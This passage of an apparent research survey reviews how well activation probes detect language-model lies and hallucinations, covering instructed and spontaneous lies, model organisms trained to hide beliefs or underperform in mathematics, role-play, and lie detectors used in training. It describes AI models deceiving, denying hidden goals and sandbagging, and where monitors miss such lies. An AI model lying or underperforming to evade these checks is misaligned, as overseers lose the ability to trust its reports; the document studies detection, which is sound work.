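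Cases where the model disobeys are the most informative, but they are rare in obedient models. If a model told to lie does so 99% of the time, researchers need about 2,500 questions to collect 25 truthful answers. Jayabahu had enough such cases for only two of five wordings of the instruction. Using only answers given under the instruction to lie, Jayabahu tested whether a probe trained to distinguish the instructions ranked actual lies above truthful answers. The probe scored 0.607 with one wording and 0.080 with the other.

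In another check, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the secret, so none of them could be a lie. A probe still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test reused conversations from training and 0.66 to 0.95 on new conversations and wordings. A probe can therefore score highly at separating these instructions even when none of the replies are lies.

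The probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues may still detect lies. Jayabahu didn't test it, and the scenarios used to evaluate it are much richer than a one-letter game. Good results on scenarios unlike the training data are some evidence that it detects more than the wording of an instruction. To show that it detects lying, a test would need to compare truthful and false replies within the same deceptive scenario.

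### Lies and mistakes in the same model

Huan and colleagues are among the few researchers who directly compare lies with honest mistakes. They either tell the model to lie or give it a job that creates an incentive to lie, such as selling a flawed product. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers told a model to lie about the capital of Australia and examined it with a logit lens, which converts an activation from an intermediate layer into the next token it favours. Wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, before the model had written anything. Switching off part of the computation at those tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. In a test with easy questions, switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens)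 reduced the rate of false answers to about what it was when the model wasn't told to lie.

If disabling a few components restores the correct answer, the model must still have had access to it, which is stronger evidence of a known falsehood than a probe score is. The result also shows why a probe that reads activations before the reply might pick up a planned answer or the processing of the instruction. In the same model, blocking information flow from words such as "lie" at around layers 11 and 12 disrupted the lying.

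Huan and colleagues then compared the activations for true answers, honest mistakes and lies. They used principal component analysis, which projects the activations onto the few directions along which they vary most. In a plot of the first two directions, honest mistakes were generally closer to true answers than lies were, and the groups separated more clearly in deeper layers. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors based on strong associations resemble correct recall. But the lies also came with a different kind of prompt, and the instruction alone could have moved them away from the other two groups. True answers given under an instruction to lie would have been a useful fourth group. The closest substitute in the plot is a set of answers that the researchers had steered towards honesty. These moved towards the true answers, but steering changes the activations directly.

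### Does either kind of probe detect the other kind of error?

There seems to be no good direct test of whether a hallucination probe flags instructed falsehoods, or of whether a lie probe flags honest mistakes. This is partly because research on lies deliberately excludes honest mistakes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) drops every question that the model normally gets wrong, and Cooney and colleagues keep only questions the model knows the answer to. This makes the labels for lies cleaner, but it leaves no confident false beliefs to test the detectors on.

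*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the best clue about hallucination probes. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu looked at cases where the judgment was confident but wrong. For example, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and give an 86% probability that this is right.

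Lu built a simple hallucination probe from the difference between a model's average activations for correct and incorrect answers, then applied it to the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the probe gave higher correctness scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that the model rejected. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. Although the probe's labels recorded only correctness, it had learned something that follows the model's own assessment when that assessment conflicts with the facts.

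If the same is true when a model lies on instruction, a hallucination probe should flag "The sky is green", because the model would reject that answer if asked neutrally. It should not flag the shaving myth if the model believes it. But Lu kept only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly in eight attempts, so the model may not have firmly believed many of the errors it endorsed. An instruction to lie might also change how the model assesses the answer. Slocum and colleagues found that a truth probe classified most false claims introduced by a prompt as true, and a hallucination probe might likewise classify an instructed falsehood as the right answer for that conversation.

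The evidence on whether lie probes detect honest mistakes is no better. The lay summary of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* says that probes can flag an intention to deceive rather than honest mistakes, and that earlier detectors sometimes flagged harmless creative writing. An informal experiment with Mistral-7B suggests otherwise. A lie probe reacted to made-up answers to unanswerable questions, but also to fiction and correct code, so it may just have detected that the model was doing something other than recalling a fact. The made-up answers also weren't confident false beliefs, so the result may not apply to honest mistakes.

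*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) finds the direction that separates questions a model can answer from questions nobody can answer, and uses it to detect lies. This is promising because lying requires knowledge, but so does answering correctly. A signal that the model knows something can therefore help identify a lie only when combined with other evidence, such as how the model responds when asked whether it was deceptive.

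A proper test would use one model and one question format. Researchers would train a hallucination probe on the model's ordinary right and wrong answers, then compare its scores for "The sky is green" and "The sky is blue", both written after an instruction to lie. If "The sky is blue" were instead an honest answer, the probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They would also test whether a lie probe separates mistakes, such as the shaving myth, from correct answers given just as confidently, with no instruction to lie in either case. An ideal contradiction detector would score 1.0 on the instructed lies and 0.5 on the honest mistakes. A falsehood detector would score 1.0 on both, and an uncertainty detector would score 0.5 on both.

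A detector that does well on instructed lies may still do poorly on other lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 when the model was prompted to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it deceived without being told to.

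## Do lie readings hold when the model plays a character or lies unprompted?

To test a lie probe, researchers need statements that the model knows are false. If they label a statement a lie when the model believes it or has only learned to repeat it, they will record a miss when the probe correctly doesn't flag it.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the claim, such as a search result. The model may assert the claim once researchers remove its reason for denying it. Or the model may have done well in training where success required learning the claim.

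### Lies with a checked belief

Much research on lie detection uses "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular flaw in order to study it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly hide. Some give weak answers unless the prompt contains a password, and may have learned only to imitate a weaker model. Another was meant to believe that its user is a woman and hide this belief, but it assumed a male user in 23% of test cases.

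The team therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender, while others invent citations or underperform in mathematics. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and the team kept only the lies where this reasoning showed the hidden belief. In one example, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

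The training texts included such reasoning, so the models could have learned it as a script. To check, the team gave the gender and mathematics models tasks unlike those in training. One was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, which requires choosing a masculine or feminine ending. The gender models based on the older Qwen used the gender they had been taught in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

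Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a way of detecting its lie, so the test set leaves out any lie that the researchers' checks can't detect.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also collected about 5,000 answers to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters:

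- The **instruction probe** follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and learns from true statements placed after honest and dishonest instructions.
- The **follow-up probe** reads the activation at the model's answer to "Did you lie in the last message?"
- The **unrelated-questions classifier** uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.
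- The **judge** is another language model that reads the conversation and the written reasoning.

All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, but the first three did much worse on the trained liars. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing would score about 0.5.

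| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe still ranks trained lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold is in the wrong place. The team set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The judge had the best balanced accuracy on trained lies, 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team kept only lies that show in the written reasoning.

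Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the instruction probe's original code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%. The very high catch rates reported for this probe are therefore probably overstated.

The team tested whether training caused the drop by prompting the models to keep the user's gender secret instead of training them to. The follow-up probe then scored 0.85, so training probably made the lie harder for it to detect. The other two detectors did poorly even on the prompted version, so this style of lie is enough to make them fail.

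Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which read many tokens and layers, on 163,016 conversations, most of which contain the evidence against the lie. They then asked each model organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, and compared the false denials with the honest ones. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models. But a simple measure of how strongly the model leans towards admitting it was untruthful did about as well, with a median of 0.91 for both methods. They also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the written reasoning.

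The exception was the mathematics model, which scored 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. Yet this is the kind of model that did best in Cooney and colleagues' check. The belief may be available to the model while it works on a mathematics problem but not while it answers a question about itself. If so, even a good belief check can mislabel a denial.

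### Whose belief counts when a model plays a role?

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model organism to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, and to deny doing so, when the prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally with free customers. The probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the denials made to free customers. One could say that the character the model plays for free customers sincerely believes it has no hidden goal.

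*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) measures lying against the model's default belief, the answer the model gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question to establish that belief. This definition avoids having to decide what a character believes, and a model that plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat counts as lying. That stretches the ordinary meaning of "lying", but the researchers chose the definition because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it.

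Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models played 15 characters who deny established facts, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 responses and pairs each character's false answers with the assistant's true ones. In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both answers follow the character's prompt.

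Three further tests cover things that a probe might mistake for honesty. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable. In the character-belief test, the prompt mentions that someone called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. In the obedience test, the model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]".

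The table shows AUROCs for Llama. The first five rows are a selection of the earlier probes.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
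| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' own data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two of the five earlier probes fall below chance when both answers follow the same prompt. Probes do even worse on the obedience test, where a score of 0.03 means the probe nearly always rates the wrong but obedient answer as the more honest one. Honest answers in ordinary training data are also obedient, so the data doesn't train a probe to distinguish honesty from obedience.

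The researchers trained their own linear probe on simple true and false statements, with and without "not". They added questions with prompts that require the false answer, and labelled both possible answers by whether they are correct. The answer that follows the prompt, which is also the likely one, is always false in those examples, so the perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising. The score of 0.98 on characters is more impressive because the training data contained no characters.

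Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the last three tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The researchers also dropped every question with a wrong default answer, so these results don't show whether the new probe tracks the model's belief or the truth.

### Does playing a character change what the model represents as true?

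In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical people and used truth probes to test whether the models' beliefs changed. They compared false claims that the person would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light. They scaled the probe's score so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1.

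Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the probe score of the old beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs 14% of the time. More thorough character training, in which the model also writes about itself in character, raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%. Another model showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Its probe score for false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, rose by 0.28. That is more than twice the rise in the thoroughly character-trained model, but it defended its false claims slightly less often, 56% of the time.

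Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says far more than what it represents as true. They caution in a footnote that the probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. This matters because the old beliefs already scored about 0.38 in the original model (0.43 after the training on 300 answers, minus the rise of 0.05), well above the average false statement. The original model presumably doesn't believe in the aether, but it has processed plenty of text written by people who did.

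For all 15 historical characters, a character prompt also lowered scores less for claims the person would have accepted than for claims they would have rejected. A probe that measured how well a claim fits the conversation would behave the same way.

The stress test supports the main conclusion. If a probe can still separate the default answer from the character's answer with an AUROC of 0.98, the model has kept information about the default answer while playing the role. Whether a lie probe detects that information depends on how researchers trained it.

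### Different lies, different probes

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, across seven datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested several kinds of probe on four of these datasets, using Mistral Small. In each pair of AUROCs in the table, the first is for a layer a fifth of the way through the model and the second is for a layer two thirds of the way through.

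| Kind of lie | Linear probe | Follow-up probe | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing itself, for example as human, to win a game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

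More complex probes brought little improvement. The type of lie used in training mattered, but no single type (fabrication, omission or exaggeration) worked best everywhere, and mixing all three was never the best choice.

The most striking case is hazardous knowledge, where a model that can answer a question about biological weapons claims not to know the answer. Only the probe trained on the benchmark's own examples detects this lie, and the other probes do far worse than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a simple fabrication.

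*The Geometry of Lies* suggests a simpler explanation. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowledge, compared with 135 of 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial as a lie gets an AUROC of 0.92 without using any activations. Treating denials as honest instead would get 0.08, close to the 0.12 that one of the benchmark's original probes scored on Llama. So a probe could fail this badly because "I do not know" resembles the honest replies in its training data, and a probe trained on the benchmark could succeed largely by learning to detect that sentence.

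The layer also matters. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.94 on this dataset when applied to Llama's middle layer, but at the benchmark's usual threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies.

### Separating knowledge from the wording of a denial

*The Geometry of Lies* (November 2026) tries to build a detector without examples of lies. Its persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. Its knowledge direction comes from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put the same reply denying knowledge after every question, so its wording can't explain the difference between the two sets.

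The most useful test compares false and honest uses of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Llama produced 78 such lies and 112 such honest replies. The knowledge direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.79, while the three main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72. Only the knowledge direction clearly outperformed random directions, 97.5% of which scored 0.73 or lower.

One persona direction, built from characters who deny or admit knowledge, flagged 88% of the false denials but also 95% of the honest ones, so it was mostly detecting the wording of a denial.

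The knowledge direction also clearly beat the random directions on Mistral (0.84 against 0.76) and barely beat them on Qwen (0.60 against 0.58). It failed on Gemma, where the researchers had only 34 lies. On models trained to hide the user's gender, it scored 0.86 with Llama but 0.44 with Mistral. Even where it scored best, the false and honest denials answer different questions, so the direction could be responding to the topic rather than to what the model knows. An ordinary lie probe at the same layer of Llama scored about as well, at 0.78.

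### Lies that nobody asked for

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* shows that a detector can score well overall and still miss most spontaneous lies. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on responses by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on those by a 70-billion-parameter one. But only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 were spontaneous. The rest came from prompts that asked for lies. At its normal threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's, while it separated prompted lies from true answers almost perfectly.

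The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. They mislead by omitting facts, softening them or inventing details around them. In one scenario, a hotel chain has delivered only 60% of the food it promised to refugee shelters. In its "deceptive" reply, the model writes that the chain is meeting 82% of its commitments, but also that the last delivery was 40% short. In another scenario, the deceptive and truthful replies disclose a security failure in nearly the same words, and the detector scores both 0.09.

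Some of these replies may not be lies. A language model assigned the labels, and two versions of its instructions produced different labels for 27 of 200 responses by the smaller model. The labels also don't establish that the model believed a particular statement to be false. The low detection rates therefore reflect both real misses and doubtful labels, in unknown proportions.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-70B's spontaneous lies and tested them on its instructed lies, and vice versa. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so.

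| Training lies | Test lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.92 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies thus transfer better to instructed lies than the reverse. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so they overlap only partly. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave fainter traces, and that a probe that has learned to detect them can easily detect the stronger traces of instructed lies. Another possible reason is that the labels for instructed lies come from the prompt, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

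The 0.92 seems hard to reconcile with a detector that misses nearly all spontaneous lies. The clarity of the lies probably explains more of the gap than the choice of scenarios does. Luikham filtered the responses before using them, and tested a single model on scenarios that another model had written. Luikham's probes could also gain from recognising scenarios that tempt the model to lie, whereas *Scaling Trends* compares a lie with a true answer in the same scenario. But a probe that read the end of Luikham's prompts, before any answer, scored only 0.60 on spontaneous lies, so recognising the scenario alone helps little.

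Hollinsworth and colleagues also got high scores on clear lies that the models weren't prompted to tell. They asked models from Chinese developers about politically sensitive subjects and kept only answers that a judge rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful. The probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They may partly be detecting official phrasing, since the judge checked whether the answers were false, not what the models believed.

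### What a silent lie probe shows

An unflagged answer is more reassuring the more lies of the relevant kind the probe catches. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are lies. If a probe catches 94% of them and flags 2% of honest answers, an unflagged answer has only a 0.7% chance of being a lie. If it catches 2% of the lies and flags 1% of honest answers, the chance is still 9.9%, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that an answer is honest.

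Both catch rates come from experiments in this section, the first on denials of a trained hidden goal and the second on subtle spontaneous lies. Someone using a probe on a new model usually doesn't know which rate is closer, because that depends on the kind of lie and the character the model is playing. A low score shows that the activations lack the pattern the probe learned from its training lies, but it can't show that an answer is true, since even a perfect lie probe would give a low score when a model sincerely repeats the shaving myth.

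## What does each case mean for using probes in oversight?

A probe's score is only useful if someone acts on it, by warning a user, looking up a fact, investigating a model or changing its training. The probe has to catch different errors for each use, and missing an error does more harm in some uses than in others.

### Warning users and declining to answer

A user who relies on warnings needs the probe to catch all three kinds of false answer. Obeso and colleagues tested a stricter approach that withholds a flagged answer instead of marking it. Llama-3.3-70B answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark while a probe scored each token. If any score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and wrote "I don't know".

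Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would then answer fewer than 12 correctly instead of fewer than 24. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical, since users want helpful answers as well as accurate ones. Some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses, which the model would withhold even with a perfect uncertainty detector.

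In long answers, false alarms are a bigger problem because most items are true. Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 names, dates and similar items, of which 100 are false. The best probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of false items at a 10% false-alarm rate. At those rates, it would flag 72 false items and 90 true ones, so more than half of the warnings would be wrong. If a better model made 20 errors in 1,000 items and the rates stayed the same, about 98 of 112 warnings would be wrong.

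The 28 errors the probe misses may also be the hardest to find by other methods. Suppose 80 of the 100 false items are guesses and 20 are confident errors, and the probe flags confident errors no more often than true items.

| Kind of item | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, uncertain guess | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| False, confident error | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| True | 900 | 90 | 810 |

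Confident errors are 20% of all errors here but 64% of those the probe misses. The probe still helps, because only 3.3% of the unflagged items are false, compared with 10% of all items. But asking the model again won't expose most of the remaining errors, because the model will repeat them. Real probes often do somewhat better than chance on confident errors, so these would usually make up a smaller share of the misses.

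The probe's training also limits which errors it can flag. Obeso and colleagues trained it mainly to find invented names, dates and citations, but many false statements, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", connect real things in the wrong way. The labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't specifically target these errors.

### A warning does not supply the right answer

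In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations that reveal an error can also be used to fix it. They used 400 descriptions of patients and messages from them, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B identified 65 of the hazards in its written replies, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

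The researchers then tried to make the model act on this information. They computed the difference between its average activations for the hazards it had caught and those it had missed, and added this difference to its activations while it wrote its reply. At the highest strength, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it caught five new hazards and missed five it had caught before, while adding a random direction instead led it to catch seven new ones. Setting 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of caught hazards changed nothing.

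The probe's score probably overstates how well the model had identified the hazards. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients' messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The researchers also used keywords to check replies for hazard warnings, so they may have counted some adequate warnings as misses.

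In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got an even more negative result with trivia questions. They pushed the activations of seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. No wrong answer became right at any of the six strengths they tried. This result is suspicious because the correction rate was still exactly zero when the models sampled their answers at random. Resampling alone should turn a few wrong guesses into right ones, so the scoring may have been faulty. The main test also pushed at only one layer and one token position, and other methods might work better.

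A simpler reason to expect such corrections to fail on many errors is that they add the same vector whatever the question is, and that vector can't contain the bakery's closing time or the name of Pennsylvania's new governor. At best, it can bring out an answer that the model has already learned. That could help with a known falsehood or a question that the model gets right in another setting, but not when the model has learned no answer or only the wrong one.

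Roy and colleagues conclude that a flag needs to lead to something else, such as declining to answer or retrieving a source.

### Sending answers to outside checking

A system that looks facts up can use a probe to decide which answers to check. In the example with 1,000 items, checking the 162 flagged ones would find 72 errors, while checking 162 at random would find about 16. Checking is slow because, as Obeso and colleagues note, one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and calls to a language model.

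The right follow-up depends on the kind of error. Rewording the question fixes some of the errors that Kim and colleagues studied, but a system that tries several wordings still has to identify the correct answer. A majority vote would usually fail, because most wordings still produce a wrong answer. For a confident false belief, as in the clock tower example, the correction has to come from outside the model.

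The outside source also has to be independent of the error. If everyone copied the wrong date for the clock tower, a web search will return the same wrong date, and only something like the town's own records can correct it. A second language model trained on the same web pages can't replace those records.

A confident false belief that the probe doesn't flag never gets checked. To catch some of these, a developer can add a detector for a particular kind of error, such as the drift probe, which worked well for selecting outdated answers to check. A developer can also check a random sample of unflagged answers. In the example, 100 unflagged items would contain about three errors on average. Random sampling is therefore an inefficient way to find errors, but it lets the developer estimate how many the probe misses and what kind they are.

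A probe can also trigger a search before the model starts to answer, when there is no output confidence to measure. The signal at that point may be weak. For Qwen2.5-7B, Roy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.63 from a probe that read the end of the question, compared with 0.75 from the model's confidence in its finished answer.

### Two models that agree

Developers often have one language model check another's work and treat agreement as a sign that the work is correct. This can expose an uncertain guess, because the second model may well guess differently. It can also expose a known falsehood, because a second model that wasn't told to lie should reject "The sky is green". The danger is a false belief that both models have learned, because they would agree on it.

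Gorbett and colleagues measured how often this happens by having pairs of models judge the same ready-made claims. They call it false agreement when both accept a claim that is false. If the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making the same mistakes. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3. False agreement is then 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%. Reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers it to 7.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.3 lowers it to 3.7%.

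The team compared the models' verdicts with those of linear probes on their activations, across 15 models and five datasets. For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. Pairs of models then falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims when judged by their outputs (30.2% without the adjustment) and on 9.1% when judged by mean-difference probes. Most of the improvement came from TruthfulQA, where the rate fell from 21.0% to 10.2%, and from RTE.

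The probes helped because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs. The chance-overlap term fell from 9.3% with the outputs to 5.4% with the probes, while the shared-mistake term hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison also gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on labelled examples and the outputs were not.

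Choosing models from different families made little difference to false agreement. With mean-difference probes, false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher between families than within them.

Logical contradictions reveal some shared errors without any truth labels. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs of opposing statements like these. In six of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true statement, so the contradiction reveals an error. In the other four, both reject the true statement, so their verdicts are consistent and can't be told apart from correct ones without labels.

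A confident false belief produces the second pattern. A model that believes the shaving myth accepts "Shaving thickens hair" and rejects "Shaving does not thicken hair", so its answers are consistent. On three of the four datasets that Gorbett and colleagues could test this way, contradictions exposed only 5% to 39% of the probes' false agreements. They exposed 71% to 98% of the false agreements between outputs, but much of that came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes" to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%.

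On the same three datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was still false. The share may be higher in practice, because the researchers expect errors to be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

Improving one detector seems to help more than adding a second. A classifier trained specifically to find false agreements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets and about 0.65 on new ones. It did as well with activations from one model as with activations from both. Logistic probes trained to separate true claims from false ones did better on the familiar datasets, reaching 0.90.

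### Looking for dishonesty

An investigator who suspects a model of lying needs to catch known falsehoods without flagging honest mistakes, because better information can fix a mistake but misleading people calls for a change in the model's instructions or training. If a company's prompt gives the wrong delivery figure and the model repeats it to a customer, the reply is false but honest, so a lie probe should not flag it.

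A lie probe is best used to choose which conversations to investigate. An outside check can establish whether a statement is false, and asking the model a neutral question in a new conversation can help show whether it was a lie or a mistake. A low probe score is not enough to establish either, especially since one detector missed more than 90% of subtle spontaneous lies.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* examines a way to use such a detector during model training. Developers often train models on pairs of responses in which a reviewer has marked the better one. In the paper's method, a lie probe flags some responses, which go to an expensive reviewer who usually recognises lies. The rest go to a cheap reviewer who is easily fooled. In the study, which simulates both reviewers, the cheap one prefers an undetected lie to a true response 73% of the time, and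 the expensive one prefers a flagged lie 12% of the time.

The researchers set the detector's threshold to catch 99% of the lies in its data. After training, 34% of the responses from a 1-billion-parameter model were undetected lies, compared with 14% from a 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model's lower rate is encouraging, but 14% is still a lot given that the detector initially missed only 1% of lies.

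The detector also has to be trained on lies like those it will encounter. When the researchers trained it on other datasets and still required it to catch nearly all lies, false alarms could rise to impractical levels, so the expensive reviewer would have to read a large share of the honest responses too. Because the prompts state the relevant facts, the experiment covers only known falsehoods. It doesn't show whether the method would reduce a model's honest mistakes or wrongly penalise them.

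### Rewarding a model for low probe scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A probe could supply the reward much more cheaply than a fact-checker. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimate that 300 training steps would cost about $344,000 with a language model searching the web and about $3,800 with their probes.

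Missed errors matter more when a probe's score is used as a training reward, because training can reinforce them. If the probe mainly detects uncertainty, a model can raise its reward by replacing a true claim it is uncertain about with a false one it is confident in. The reward could also teach the model to hedge or say less.

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire avoid rewarding silence directly. One probe finds factual claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it and writes a short note. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores contribute to the reward. The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web for evidence.

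The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer errors on its own. Another 13 came from notes that fixed or retracted individual claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting the notes into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of this last effect doesn't need the training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, reports that inserting notes by the original model already gave a reduction of 24.9 points.

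The model made about as many factual claims after training, averaging 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6 before, or 59.1 with the notes inserted. In a blind comparison that took completeness and specificity into account, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. These results don't show whether the 10-point improvement came from getting the same facts right more often or from choosing facts that were easier to get right. The grader may also share some errors with the probes, since Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation.

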